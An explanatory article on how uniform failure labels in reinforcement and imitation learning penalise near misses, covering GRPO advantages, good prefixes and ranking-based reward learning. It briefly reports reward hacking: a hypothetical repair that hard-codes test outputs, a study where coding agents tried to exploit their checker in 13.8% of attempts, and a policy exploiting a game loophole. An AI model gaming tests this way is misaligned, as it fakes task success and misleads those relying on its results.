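# Punishing near misses: what agents learn when every failed attempt gets the same low label

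## What a single failure label tells a learner

Machine-learning systems that act in many steps, such as robots that fold laundry or language models that repair software, learn from their own or others' attempts at a task. Training requires some measure of how each attempt went, but often only the end result is judged. Every failed attempt then gets the same low score, called a *uniform failure label*, whether it went wrong at the last step or made no progress at all. These labels are easy to produce and fairly objective, but a learner trained on them may come to avoid the good steps in failed attempts.

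An *attempt* is one complete run at a task, which technical papers call a *trajectory* or *rollout*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the steps, usually a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next action. Training changes those probabilities. For a language model, the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *reward* is a number that scores an attempt or part of one. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes its own attempts, and training shifts it toward those that earned more reward. In imitation learning, it copies *demonstrations*, which are attempts that a person or another system supplies. Where the task allows, the reward comes from an *automatic checker*, a program that inspects the result. For software, this is usually a suite of tests that runs the changed code.

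### Four attempts at one repair

Suppose a language model tries four times to repair the same faulty program, and ten tests judge each repair.

| Attempt | What happens | Tests passed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct repair | 10 | 1 |
| B | Right fix, but with one boundary wrong | 4 | 0 |
| C | Finds the faulty function, then runs out of time | 2 | 0 |
| D | Prints hard-coded outputs that match some of the tests | 7 | 0 |

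A programmer reading the four attempts would put B, C and D in different classes. B needs one small correction, and C at least targets the right part of the code. D is a cheat that passes more tests than B or C, so a reward based on the share of passed tests would score it above both.

*SWE-Master* (2026) describes a real training run much like this, with four attempts per problem and a reward of 1 only for a patch that passed every test. Early on, about 20% of the attempts ran out of budget without submitting anything and scored 0. When the researchers tested the unsubmitted patches, about 24.3% already resolved the issue. Those attempts were further along than C, because the model had finished the repair and gone on checking it. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed, which the researchers attribute partly to those zeros. To fix this, they submitted whatever patch existed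 when the budget ran out and gave it half the usual reward if it worked.

Attempts like B and D also occur. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 very long programming tasks to 13 combinations of agent and model. On some of these tasks, a flaw in the user interface is enough to ruin the score even when the code passes every other test. In 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, the agent tried to exploit the checker or its surroundings instead of doing the work. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a pass/fail reward puts all unsuccessful repairs in a single class. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that some failed repairs locate the relevant code or gather useful evidence while others achieve little, but all of them get zero.

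### Four uses of the label

A score of 0 does nothing by itself. Its effect on B, C and D depends on what the training procedure does with it.

The simplest procedure discards the failures and trains on A alone. Researchers commonly do this when they tune a language model on recorded attempts, but it is wasteful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) observed in *NAT* that discarding failures removes over 80% of the data in typical collections.

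A second procedure pushes the policy away from the failures by lowering the probability of the actions in B, C and D. Much reinforcement learning of language models works this way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares it with a method that samples fresh attempts and trains only on the correct ones. That method "does not penalize incorrect responses". The penalizing method did better, but it also graded its rewards with a trained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

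Robotics researchers have also used failures to work out what a task rewards. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behavior and infers a reward that would explain it. In a 2016 method by Shiarlis and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an attempt, which for a repair might include the number of files opened. The learner then seeks a policy whose features match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that the method needs someone to label the demonstrations as successes or failures.

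The last option is to mark the failures as bad examples and train on them too. Wang and colleagues added a request to each training question for either a correct or an incorrect solution, depending on the attempt's label. After training, they used only the request for a correct solution. On four sets of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9% this way, against 51.0% after training on successes alone. Adding the failures without marking them gave 54.9%, so most of the gain came from the failed attempts rather than the marking. The attempts came from GPT-3.5, a more capable model than the learner, and its failures probably contain more worth copying than the learner's own.

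Marking has had mixed results on robots. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to predict how far the robot was from success, and used it to mark each action as good or bad depending on whether it had improved matters. They trained the policy on all the data and then ran it with the good mark. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method, which also included human corrections, more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, instead gave each whole attempt a single mark by adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to the instruction. In one comparison, adding the failures lowered the policy's score on its training tasks from 9 to 2 and left its score on new tasks about the same (3 against 2). The total amount of training was the same in both conditions,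 so the policy that also trained on failures saw each success less often, which may explain part of the drop.

Only the second use punishes B, C and D directly. Inferring a reward can punish them indirectly, if the inferred reward penalizes features they have. Discarding and marking involve no penalty, but discarding can still make B less likely, because probabilities sum to one and raising A's probability lowers the total probability of all other attempts. The steps that B shares with A become more likely along with A.

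### How a zero becomes a penalty

If training multiplied each attempt's update by its raw reward, a reward of 0 would erase the update, just as discarding the attempt would. Training penalizes a failed attempt when it subtracts an average from the reward before multiplying.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a standard algorithm for training language models with automatic checkers, and *DeepSeekMath* introduced it. The policy makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the group:

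advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of an attempt's actions, a negative one lowers it, and every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. The rewards for the four repairs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation, by the formula Wu and colleagues give, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and B, C and D each get −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Software that divides by one less than the group size when computing the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) The tokens with which C found the faulty function get the same negative advantage as the tokens with which D faked its outputs.

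The size of the penalty depends on how the other attempts went. Write p for the share of the group that succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the short proof that each success then gets +√((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). In a group of eight:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
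| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

So the same attempt B gets −0.58 when one of the other three attempts succeeds and −1.73 when all three do. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes the same pattern in actual training, where failures become fewer and their negative advantages grow larger as accuracy rises. Within a group, the positive and negative advantages always balance, and their combined size is greatest when half the attempts succeed. A single failure among many successes gets a large penalty, but such penalties are rare on problems where the policy seldom fails.

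The variant in *SWE-Master* instead compares each attempt with the mean of the others and skips the division, so a failure gets −0.33 when one attempt in four succeeds and −1 when three do. The penalty still grows with the success rate, but it never exceeds 1.

Now suppose A had failed too. All four rewards are 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero), and the checker's verdict produces no update. B is not penalized, but the policy also learns nothing from having come close. The policy can still change for other reasons, because the original form of GRPO has a separate term that keeps it near an earlier version of itself, and training on other problems updates the same network.

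Such groups can be the majority. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts during one training run on grade-school math problems. Every attempt failed in 54.75% of the groups and succeeded in another 14.5%. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts contains only failures with probability (1−p)^G, which is about 66% when p is 0.1 and G is 4. This algorithm therefore penalizes failures least on hard problems, where near misses might be most worth keeping.

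Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed label of +1 for success and −1 for failure, with no group average. Each failure then gets the full penalty, even when every attempt in the group fails. Over seven runs with groups of four, accuracy reached 73.8%, against 28.4% for a close variant of GRPO and 25.5% for the untrained model. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%. These results count against the view that punishing all failures alike must do harm. The researchers also prove that penalizing failures sampled from the policy raises the chance of success on average, because the probabilities of success and failure sum to one. The proof covers the total probability of correct answers, but not what happens to a particular useful step inside a wrong answer.

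### Suppression, and the argument that it happens

*Suppression* here means a fall in the probability of a useful behavior, relative to either the untrained policy or the same policy trained with a finer label that separates B from D. The choice of baseline can change whether a behavior counts as suppressed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy opens the faulty function in 30% of its attempts before training, 40% after training with the uniform label, and 55% after training with a finer one. The behavior is 10 percentage points more common after training with the uniform label than before, so it is suppressed only relative to training with the finer label, by 15 points.

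Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied how penalties on wrong answers spill over to similar correct ones. They measured how the probability of correct answers changed after a single GRPO update, then repeated the update with every negative advantage set to zero. Removing the penalties is cruder than refining the label, but it separates the penalties' effect from that of the rest of the update.

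The claim that uniform failure labels suppress useful behavior, to the learner's cost, rests on four premises. It needs all of them.

1. **Failed attempts contain useful behavior.** Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers to math problems and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. A correct step need not be a useful one, however: restating the problem would count.

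2. **The learner applies the label to that behavior.** GRPO does so whenever a group contains both successes and failures, because its penalty covers every token of a failed attempt. A procedure that discards failures does not, and neither does GRPO when the whole group fails.

3. **Successes do not cancel the penalty.** A presumably had to find the faulty function too. If it took the same steps as C to get there, those steps get +1.73 from A as well as −0.58 from C. Liu and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two updates to a shared opening. An opening that appears only in failures has nothing to offset its penalty.

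4. **The loss harms the trained policy.** Making D rarer is the purpose of the exercise. Even a decline in B may cost little if the policy now produces A instead. It does harm if the policy later meets a problem that A's approach cannot solve and B's could have.

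## Near misses, useful exploration and attempts with nothing to keep

A *near miss* is a failed attempt that contains most of what success needs. *Useful exploration* also fails, but it yields information or reaches a state that makes later success more likely. Other failures are neither, and penalizing them in training loses nothing. Sorting failures this way requires a measure of how close each one came to success, and the three main measures often give different results.

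### Three measures of nearness

The simplest measure compares the final result with a correct one. For a bug fix, that could mean the share of tests passed, or the overlap between the patch and the developers' fix. Overlap is a poor guide, because most bugs have several valid fixes. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared patches from three coding agents with the developers' fixes on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. Only 21% to 34% of the successful patches changed the same functions as the developers' fixes. For one agent on one version of the benchmark, failed patches did so slightly more often than successful ones (27.2% against 26.6%).

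Another measure is the length of the *good prefix*, the steps before an attempt's first error. A person or a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps, has to find that error. The measure ignores everything after it. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a long attempt at summing the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly found 14 terms running from 105 to 196, but then added 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which led to a total of 2093. Later it added the terms one at a time and got the right total, 2107, but then it went back to the faulty calculation and answered 2093. The good prefix is only the first of the attempt's 15 parts, even though the right answer appears later.

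The last measure is the chance of success when a stated policy continues from a given point. Researchers estimate it by cutting an attempt at that point, letting the policy finish it many times and counting the successes. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, did this with a small language model's failed attempts at problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition. They cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they display, the success rate was high from early points, then fell sharply and stayed low. They also measured the success rate from the question alone, which makes it possible to calculate what a partial attempt is worth:

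gain = chance of success from this point − chance of success from the start

Restating the problem is a correct step, but its gain is about zero. An opening that misleads the policy has a negative gain. When an agent gathers information as it works, the continuation starts with everything the agent has seen so far, so a test run that rules out a wrong theory can raise the chance of success. This measure therefore also counts useful exploration, as long as the benefit comes within the same attempt.

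*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser version, in which a failure is "locally recoverable" if at least one continuation from its last valid part reaches the right answer. Whether a failure counts as recoverable therefore depends on how many continuations the researchers sample. If each continuation has a 2% chance of success, sampling 32 gives about a 48% chance of at least one success.

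### Where the measures disagree

The table applies the measures to the failed repairs B, C and D and to two pieces of mathematics. The last column is a judgment because it depends on the policy.

| Attempt | Final result | Good prefix | Chance of success from the end of the good prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: right fix, one boundary wrong | 4 of 10 tests | Nearly everything | High |
| C: finds the faulty function, runs out of time | 2 of 10 tests | Everything | High, if the policy can write the fix |
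| D: hard-coded outputs | 7 of 10 tests | Little | About the same as starting over |
| Proof with an early sign error | Wrong by a sign | A few steps | Slightly better than starting over |
| Right answer from bad reasoning | Correct | One step of four | High, if the problem is easy |

D came nearest to success as measured by tests passed, but C ranked first on good prefix because it stopped before it could make a mistake. An attempt that ended after reading the bug report would score just as well on good prefix, so a high score can simply mean that the agent did little.

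Suppose the proof has 20 steps, the sign error is in step 3, and each later step follows validly from the one before. The good prefix is then 10% of the proof. A teacher would probably call the proof a near miss, since correcting the sign and carrying the change through would repair it. The chance of success depends on where the policy takes over. If it starts just before the error, it has only two steps to build on. If it starts from the end, it might finish almost at once by rechecking the earlier steps, but without rechecking them it never will. Yang and colleagues' rules for labeling steps count all 17 later steps as incorrect, because they build on an error without fixing it or trying a new approach.

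The last row comes from Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*. A model had to count the ways to choose four courses from six, with English compulsory and at least one of two mathematics courses. It split the problem into three cases of 3 ways each and double-counted in two of them, but still reached the right total of 9. This attempt would get a label of 1. The researchers also read ten right and ten wrong solutions from one model. They judged four of the right solutions fundamentally flawed and found only minor problems in six of the wrong ones. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but in some cases the worse reasoning clearly got the higher label.

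### How much of a failed attempt is correct

The first premise of the suppression argument draws on Liu and colleagues' findings that 88% of wrong math answers contained a correct step and that the average good prefix made up 34% of the answer. Both figures depend on how the researchers located errors. The answers came from the first part of a training run with a 4-billion-parameter model. A process reward model scored each step, and the first step to score below 0.8 counted as the first error. The researchers also had a larger model, GPT-o1, locate the first error in about 300 answers. The two models picked the same step in 60.3% of cases, while the process reward model picked an earlier step in 25.0% and a later one in 9.3%. Liu and colleagues infer that the true good prefixes are probably longer than 34%. Their inference is supported by a benchmark with known first errors, where the process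 reward model also erred early more often than late (25.0% against 7.3%).

Yang and colleagues also counted correct steps after the first error in 14,896 wrong answers from a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons at length. Correct steps made up 55% of the text when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge and 32% when a process reward model was. The two judges agreed on only 22%. The estimate therefore varies by up to a factor of 2.5, depending on which judge is used and whether both must agree.

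Failed attempts at software repair often get partway to a fix. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed attempts had edited the right files in 72% to 81% of cases on one version of SWE-bench and 59% to 67% on another. Successful patches did so more than 90% of the time, so the developers' fix is a reasonable guide to which files need editing, though not to which functions.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, had a language model identify the earliest stage at which each failed repair went wrong. These are their results for two models from one family, working with the same tools on the same 500 problems:

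| | 30 billion parameters | 550 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 374 | 171 |
| Missed the right file | 56.3% | 16.4% |
| Right file, wrong lines | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Right lines, bad or missing patch | 32.4% | 64.9% |
| Failed at verification | 2.1% | 7.0% |

Attempts B and C would both fall in the patch row. That row holds about 121 of the small model's attempts and 111 of the large model's, which are a third of the small model's failures and two thirds of the large model's. The large model's failures are closer to success on average because it rarely misses the file (about 28 times, against 211 for the small model). As a policy improves, GRPO's growing penalties therefore probably fall more often on near misses.

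### Continuing from a good prefix

Liu and colleagues also tested whether good prefixes help the policy succeed, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They sampled 32 full attempts at each problem, cut the failures back to their good prefixes, and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On one problem, at least one original attempt had succeeded but no continuation did.

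When all 32 attempts fail, this procedure can produce up to 32 × 32 = 1,024 continuations, so the policy gets many more tries from the prefixes than it had from the start. More sampling helps even without prefixes. The researchers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts succeeds, for a GRPO-trained version of the same model. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, it rises from 38.3% with 32 attempts to 49.9% with 128, or about 5.8 points per doubling. If that pace held for the five doublings from 32 to 1,024, fresh attempts alone would solve another 29% of the problems, or nearly nine in 30. This rough estimate is about as large as the effect credited to the prefixes. Some correct answers could also be luck, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and only the final answer counted.

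The experiment does show that a policy could start from the openings of these failed attempts and still succeed, but it is uncertain whether the openings helped. Finding out would require running as many fresh attempts as continuations, or making the comparison of success rates that Jeon and colleagues set up. Continuations are also shorter than full attempts and so take less compute, an advantage that a count of samples doesn't capture.

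### Training on wrong answers alone

If failed attempts contain useful behavior, a model should improve by copying them. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter base model on 19,000 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. They trained another copy on 19,000 right answers to the same problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
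| Wrong answers only | 41.67% | 34.00% |
| Right answers only | 52.75% | 39.42% |
| Comparison model | 10.00% | 13.33% |

Relative to the comparison model, training on wrong answers brought roughly three quarters of the gain that training on right answers did. The exact share is uncertain because the comparison model is the instruction-tuned version, while the researchers say they trained the base version. The wrong answers may also have been better than typical failures, since R1 had also produced a right answer to every problem in the set.

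Some of the gain could come from style. R1 writes long solutions in which it checks itself and changes course, and a model might benefit from that habit even if the mathematics were nonsense. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but Chandra and colleagues ran a relevant experiment on a smaller scale. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on several kinds of solutions to math problems and tested it on 500 others:

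| Training data | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Human solutions | 17% |
| Human solutions, reworded by a 27-billion-parameter model | 20% |
| The larger model's right answers | 23% |
| The larger model's wrong answers | 19% |
| The larger model's deliberately flawed answers | 8% |

The flawed answers were as easy for the learner to predict as the ordinary wrong ones, with almost the same training loss at the start (0.59 and 0.58, against 0.86 for human solutions). Training on them still left the model worse than no training, so style alone does not explain why wrong answers help. Style still seems to matter, because rewording the human solutions added 3 points, and 7 points for a 9-billion-parameter learner. The 11-point gap between wrong and flawed answers may overstate what correct steps contribute, because the flawed answers contained invented formulas and false lemmas that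 could themselves do harm.

The results vary by task. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target number by exact arithmetic, the same small model reached 16% after training on wrong answers and 36% after training on right ones. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), a model trained only on reasoning that led to incorrect answers did much worse than one trained on correct reasoning, and mixing the two was worse than using correct reasoning alone. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) supports the style explanation. Its best final answers came from models trained on incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the models learned the structure of the reasoning and ignored its meaning. But those models saw the right answer every time, unlike Yang and colleagues' learner.

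Wrong answers can help training for reasons besides the correct steps they contain. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that training on wrong answers as well as right ones improved results outside the training domain. They attribute this partly to valid intermediate reasoning, but also to less overfitting and a policy that spreads its probability over more options. Removing wrong answers can also change which problems the learner sees. When *Hint Tuning* (2026) filtered 1,000 attempts down to the 421 with correct answers, the filter mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems. Models trained on all 1,000 attempts adjusted the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the problem, while models trained on the filtered set largely did not.

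Near misses can also be useful examples of what to avoid. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses make much stronger negative examples than random wrong answers. A near miss differs from a success in only a few places, so comparing the two can help the learner find the mistake. A penalty spread over every step does not identify those places by itself.

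### Useful to which policy

Learning to find the faulty function, as C did, helps only a policy that has trouble finding it but can write the fix once it has. Suppose three policies differ in these two skills (the numbers are invented).

| Policy | Finds the function | Fixes it once found | Success from the start | Success from C's last step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at searching | 30% | 80% | 24% | 80% | 56 points |
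| Strong at both | 95% | 80% | 76% | 80% | 4 points |
| Unable to write the fix | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The same steps help one policy a great deal and the others hardly at all. Fan and colleagues' two models differ in a similar way. The smaller one often misses the right file, so starting it from steps that already reach that file could help a lot, though bad patches would still limit the benefit. The larger one usually finds the file by itself.

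Training changes the policy, which changes the value of a given opening. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training models to continue from the openings of wrong answers, so that they learn to recover from early mistakes. To measure recovery, the researchers had each of five models continue its own wrong answers to 131 math problems from nine points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Differences between the models' results therefore reflect both how well each model recovers and how bad its openings were. Giving every model the same openings would separate these two effects.

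The source of the failed attempts matters for the same reason. Training on R1's wrong answers could teach the 14-billion-parameter model steps that it seldom produced. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the failed attempts itself, so it can already produce the useful steps in them. Training it to copy those steps may add little, but penalizing them could make it less likely to take them again.

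## Ranked demonstrations compared with good and bad labels

A programmer could rank the four repairs from best to worst (A, B, C, D) instead of labeling A good and the rest bad. Attempts ordered by quality are called *ranked demonstrations*. The main methods for learning from them infer a reward function through inverse reinforcement learning, then train a policy to maximize that reward.

Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. A reward of zero everywhere meets that requirement, because every attempt is then equally good. Poor demonstrations also lead to a reward that favors poor behavior, so the trained policy seldom does better than the demonstrator. A ranking rules out the all-zero reward, since a better attempt must earn more than a worse one. It also allows for all the demonstrations being bad.

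### How T-REX fits a reward to a ranking

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It trains a neural network to give a reward to each state that an attempt passes through. The sum of these rewards is the attempt's predicted *return*, and training adjusts the network until higher-ranked attempts have higher returns. Here are two of the repairs, with invented rewards:

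| Attempt | Start | Middle | End | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Reads the bug report: 0.5 | Opens the faulty function: 0.9 | Submits a patch with a wrong boundary: 0.6 | 2.0 |
| D | Reads the bug report: 0.5 | Opens the tests: 0.3 | Submits hard-coded outputs: 0.2 | 1.0 |

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two returns into a probability that one attempt is better:

P(B better than D) = e^R(B) / (e^R(B) + e^R(D))

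If the network gives B a return of 2 and D a return of 1, the probability that B ranks above D is about 0.73. The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the programmer's order. The loss is therefore −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the programmer ranks B above D, and about 1.31 if the programmer ranks D above B. When the programmer ranks B above D, the update pushes B's return up and D's down, each with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. The push weakens as B's return rises further above D's, and at a gap of 4 it is about 0.02.

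A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. A low-ranked attempt affects the policy only through this reward, so it never directly lowers the probability of its own actions.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 attempts by partly trained agents and ranked them by their true scores. The policy T-REX learned from each ranking beat the best of the 12 attempts in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so typical results would be lower. T-REX also beat two imitation methods in seven games. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from ranked failures to do better than any of them, but it doesn't show that rankings work better than good and bad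 labels, because neither of the other methods used such labels.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, avoided the work of ranking attempts by hand with a method called D-REX. It first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then runs that policy with different amounts of noise, replacing each action with a random one at a set probability, and ranks attempts with less noise above attempts with more. Finally, it uses T-REX to learn a reward function from these rankings.

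For Atari games, the researchers used five noise levels from 2% to 100% and made 20 attempts at each. D-REX pairs only attempts from different noise levels, which gives 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs. It beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5, compared with 14 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

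D-REX assumes that adding more noise to a copied policy makes its behavior worse, and that the policy starts out much better than random. In tests by Brown and colleagues on two simulated robots and seven games, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. A single noisy attempt may still get lucky and do better than a less noisy one.

When more noise makes performance worse, as D-REX assumes, noise levels can be used to rank failures that would otherwise all get the same failure label. Over 100 steps, 2% noise replaces at least one action in about 87% of attempts. If one wrong action ruins the result, most attempts at 2% noise fail, as do nearly all at 50%, but D-REX would still rank the 2% attempts higher.

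The researchers also prove that a ranking can rule out wrong rewards that fit the best behavior. In some tasks, a reward learned from an expert correctly makes the expert's policy the best one but gives two other policies the same return, even though one is far worse than the other. Ranking attempts by all three policies rules that reward out. A uniform failure label likewise fails to distinguish B from D.

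### Counting the comparisons

Ranking twenty attempts in strict order gives 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ordered pairs. Good/bad labels order only the pairs with one good and one bad attempt.

| What is known about 20 attempts | Ordered pairs | Bits of information |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 190 | 61.1 |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 100 | 17.5 |
| 1 success, 19 failures | 19 | 4.3 |

With one success, all 171 missing pairs compare one failure with another. The last column gives the number of yes/no answers needed to pick out one ranking or split, if all are equally likely. By that measure, the labels lose even more information than the pair counts suggest, because all 190 pairs follow from 19 comparisons between neighbors in the ranking.

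However, a learner may not need many pairs. Brown and colleagues prove that seven comparisons are enough to rule out 99% of the possible rewards if each comparison cuts the possibilities at random. Real comparisons are less varied, and many rule out rewards that others have already ruled out.

A recent experiment with a simulated robot arm also suggests that pair counts are a poor guide. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had the AI model GPT-5.6 Luna judge pictures of the arm. It either chose the better of two pictures or ranked three, four or five. Ranking five gives ten pairs per question instead of one. The researchers either split each ranking into pairs or fitted it as a whole, treating it as repeated choices of the best remaining item. The table gives success rates after the same number of questions.

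| Pictures judged at once | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Five, fitted as a whole | 81% | 54% | 26% |

Longer rankings did not consistently help. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The researchers had expected that there might be a trade-off, because a longer list is more likely to contain pictures too similar to order reliably.

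Unlike good and bad labels, rankings don't show whether an attempt was good or bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) note that someone comparing attempts cannot say, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" The learner therefore can't tell twenty ranked failures from twenty ranked successes. Rankings also don't show how much better one attempt is than another, so a near miss could be just behind the success above it or far behind. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. They construct cases in which such limits determine the reward almost perfectly while a ranking-based method keeps a fixed error. Their approach requires someone to supply the limits.

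Rating each attempt on a scale is a compromise between ranking attempts and labeling them good or bad. Sorting 20 attempts into four classes of five gives 150 ordered pairs and still identifies the bad attempts. In simulated walking tasks, White and colleagues found that using more classes improved the results for a two-legged robot but worsened them for a four-legged one. They suspect that the class boundaries were badly placed for the four-legged robot. A finer scale also helps only if the grader uses the extra levels. In *IdeaReward* (2026), language models that rated research ideas in whole numbers often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40–60% of pairs.

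### No stated order and a stated tie

Giving B and D the same label could mean that they are equally bad, or just that nobody has compared them. An uncompared pair adds nothing to the Bradley-Terry loss. For ties, *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to average the losses for the two possible orders. With returns of 2 and 1, that gives (0.31 + 1.31) / 2 = 0.81. The average is lowest, at 0.69, when the returns are equal, so training moves the returns of B and D closer together.

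If B and D are never compared, the network can still learn that B is better. Suppose the only comparisons rank A above B and A above D, and that A and B both opened the faulty function while D did not. Comparing A with D raises the reward for opening that function. Comparing A with B does not change that reward, because both opened it. B's reward therefore rises relative to D's.

GRPO has no such network between the label and the policy. It gives B and D the same advantage, so their shared label has the same effect as explicitly ranking them as tied.

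Researchers who simulate human judges often distinguish the two cases. The judge in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) skips a question when both attempts are poor and answers "equal" only when they are nearly indistinguishable. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) allows a tie between two robot videos only if both show the same level of completion. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to recorded attempts, only some of which are ranked, and leaves the unranked ones out of the comparisons.

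*RENEW* (2026) compared including tied pairs with leaving them out, for models that predict what happens next in three puzzles, and found small, inconsistent differences. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties cut one method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised another's from 0.078 to 0.085. Those ties were real, since both candidates had exactly the same error, but a uniform failure label also creates false ties between attempts that differ in quality.

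In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) provide a closer test by comparing two ways of learning a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The older method, from White and colleagues, pulls the predicted returns of all attempts in a class toward the middle of that class. The newer method, R4, repeatedly takes one attempt from each class and penalizes only errors in their predicted order, so it imposes no order within a class. Kharyal and colleagues prove that the true reward fits R4's objective perfectly if the ratings are correct and the network can represent that reward. The true reward may not fit the older objective perfectly, because attempts with the same rating can have different true returns.

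Eight people rated recorded attempts by a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both. On the arm, policies trained with R4 averaged a return of −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the older method. On the hopping robot, they averaged 1,410, compared with 724. R4 leaves the order open within a class, which probably explains part of the gain, but the older method also differs in having to estimate where each class begins and ends.

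In experiments with simulated ratings, Kharyal and colleagues also divided poor attempts into finer classes early in training, when most attempts were poor, and merged them into fewer classes once better attempts appeared. In one walking task, where scores ran up to about 1,000, the scale had nine classes for scores below 100 at the start of training and three at the end. They did not test this choice separately.

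### A full ranking against good and bad labels

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) directly compares a full ranking with good and bad labels. Its method, Bayesian REX, uses the same pairwise formula as T-REX, but draws many plausible rewards and trains the policy on their average instead of finding one best reward.

The test used 100 random worlds, each a 6-by-6 grid with four kinds of feature scattered over it. The true reward was a weighted sum of those features. In each world, the researchers generated 20 random walks of up to 20 steps and ranked them by true reward. Bayesian REX received the whole ranking, while an older method for learning from good and bad demonstrations received only the top few walks, labeled good, and the bottom few, labeled bad. *Policy loss* is how far the final policy's return falls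 short of the best possible.

| Information about the 20 walks | Ordered pairs | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0 | 3.078 |
| Top 5% good, bottom 5% bad (1 and 1) | 1 | 1.120 |
| Top 10% good, bottom 10% bad (2 and 2) | 4 | 0.843 |
| Top 25% good, bottom 25% bad (5 and 5) | 25 | 1.124 |
| Top 50% good, bottom 50% bad (10 and 10) | 100 | 2.111 |
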